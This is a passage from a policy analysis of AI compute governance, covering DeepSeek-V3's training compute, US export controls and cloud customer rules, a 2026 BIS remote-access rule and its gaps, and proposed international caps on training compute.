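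Training DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 × (3.7 × 10^10 active parameters) × (1.48 × 10^13 training tokens). That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, yet V3 did better on many tests. Typical gains in training efficiency over five months would reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 1.3 to 2.

DeepSeek clearly adapted some of its methods to the chips it had, arranging the work so that the H800s could keep calculating while data crossed their slower connections. Judging from the training figures, the chips ran at about a third of their standard peak speed, near the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. That slightly overstates their efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a less precise format that allows a higher peak. Still, the 2022 limit on connections evidently did not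 severely hamper the run.

But V3 saved the most by using only a small part of the model for each token, a method that works on any chip. Developers with plenty of computing power also use it, as Amazon did with Ergo. The comparison with Llama also exaggerates DeepSeek's achievement, because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token. And V3 is weak evidence of what the tighter limits of 2023 did, since Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for a year and it did arithmetic as fast as an H100.

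Scarcity can make a developer more efficient and still slow it down. Suppose a laboratory has a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have, and the shortage leads it to find methods that get 1.5 times as much out of each chip. It can then do as much as its old methods would have done with 37.5% of the full number of chips. It would have to become four times as efficient to lose nothing. Even then, it would gain no advantage from methods that its rivals could copy, and DeepSeek published V3's weights and a detailed account of how it trained the model.

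Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly complained of limited computing power. These complaints may be partly aimed at investors or officials, but they fit the heavy spending on smuggled and rented chips, since a company that could do without the chips would not pay double for them. Chinese open models also still trail the best closed ones by months, though many things besides chips could explain that.

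### What cloud providers must check and report

President Biden's 2023 order covered renting computing power as well as training AI models. It called for US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also required reports on any computing cluster that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, a threshold equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at their standard peak speed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule on customer identification.

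By April 2026, more than a year after President Trump revoked the order, the proposed rule had not taken effect. That month, ChinaTalk urged the department to implement the rule and reported that none of the four big US cloud companies would disclose what share of their computing power served Chinese customers.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing power that customers use over the internet, but the bill has not become law. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that senators have proposed other bills, including one that would have the Commerce Department track chips after their sale.

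In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or about 20 other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s. If those chips ran at 35% of their peak speed for a year, they would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, slightly too few to train a model at the EU's threshold.

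The rule requires chip sellers to find out whom a data centre serves and who ultimately owns those companies. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to the listed companies have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the seller reports the shipments every month.

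The rule still leaves several routes open:

- It does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. Nanos and colleagues note that it could even build its own data centre there and use it from abroad.
- It exempts data centres that serve the listed companies only with systems for recommending products or content. One company, probably ByteDance, supplies 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, and the effect of the rule will depend heavily on how BIS checks what such customers do.
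- It may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought that it needed new powers to control remote access.

ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, every 10 percentage points of Chinese renting that the rule stops will have delayed China's most useful computing power by a little over a month. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of the renting to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. Early reactions suggest that companies are taking the rule seriously. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

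A government can't learn from any of these requirements how large a model anyone has trained. They cover who uses the chips and where, and they barely apply to a US cloud company serving a US developer within the country. So most American data centres already appear to be unmonitored providers for the purposes of a compute threshold.

Better monitoring would be feasible because cloud companies already keep billing records of chip use. Ansari adds that, in cooperative tests, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. But each company sees only its own customers, so if a developer divides its work among several, none of them may notice.

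The evasion cases in Epoch AI's database all concern export controls, and none involves a developer that changed cloud provider to avoid a compute threshold. A developer could have done so unnoticed, since thresholds rely on self-reported figures and a hidden run would be hard to detect. But developers have little to gain from switching. Their training compute counts toward the threshold no matter who owns the chips, so a new provider would help only a developer that was also willing to lie. Moving to another country would not help much either if the developer still wanted to sell its model in Europe.

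### Proposed caps on training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the compute caps in four international agreements proposed in 2025 by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table also shows how long a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 35% of peak speed would take to reach each cap.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the cap | Clusters it would monitor or license |
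|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | Above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 5 weeks | No size given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 9 years | Above 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 9 years | Above 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s |

Miotti and colleagues would also ban clusters faster than about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those faster than about 100,000. Scher and colleagues would set a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, which addresses the problem that a little extra training can now add a lot of ability.

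A cap works only under the two conditions in *The Closing Window*: training dangerous models requires large, monitored clusters, and models below the cap stay safe. Raising the cap makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be easier to enforce, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could not reach it for years. But it would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out even DeepSeek-V3, but the same hidden cluster could exceed it in about three days.

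Finding hidden clusters is harder than monitoring known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can generally pick out a data centre of 10,000 H100s or more by its cooling equipment, while much smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. If the owner hid the site, inspectors could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records help, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million of the roughly 20 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count to remain untraced even after further research.

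Past export controls may have made this problem worse. Smugglers leave few records, so the chips they moved into China to evade those controls would be among the hardest to find if governments later agreed on a new restriction.

Better training methods threaten both conditions. Sixteen H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a sixth of the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after about 19 months, a year of training on those 16 chips could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today, and the cluster would still be small enough to avoid monitoring. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken the first condition in much the same way.

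Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well as training itself. That would slow the erosion, but governments would have to monitor what researchers work on, which is more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify. A failure would also be difficult to undo. *The Closing Window* notes that a model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, so once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters.

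### Why a ban gives developers more reason to move

A developer loses its model under a ban, but under a reporting duty it can keep the model by paying to comply. It will therefore never spend more on avoiding the duty than compliance would cost.

A cap can give developers a much stronger incentive to train elsewhere than a threshold does. Suppose, as in the earlier example about shrinking training runs, that a developer plans a 10^26 FLOP run costing $250 million, each doubling of compute adds the same value, and compliance costs $10 million. Under a threshold, moving abroad is worthwhile only if it costs less than $10 million. Under a 10^25 FLOP cap, the developer would save $225 million on the run but lose about $575 million in value. It would therefore pay up to $350 million to train elsewhere, 35 times as much as under the threshold.

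Chinese companies' response to the export controls fits this. They have paid large premiums for smuggled chips and rented whole data centres in Malaysia. There is no sign of a comparable response to the EU and state laws.

A worldwide cap should displace less training than the export controls do, for two reasons. It would limit a developer's rivals too, which would remove some of the pressure to keep up, although a developer that cheated successfully would gain a larger lead. China would also have to enforce the cap on its own companies, whereas today it has no duty to stop them from using American chips.

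If only some countries adopted a cap, developers could still train legally in the others. Those countries would not need AI developers of their own. Malaysia became the main place where Chinese companies rent computing power because it offered land, electricity and legal chip imports. A treaty between the United States and China alone would leave developers from both countries with a reason to look for other sites like those in Malaysia's Johor state.
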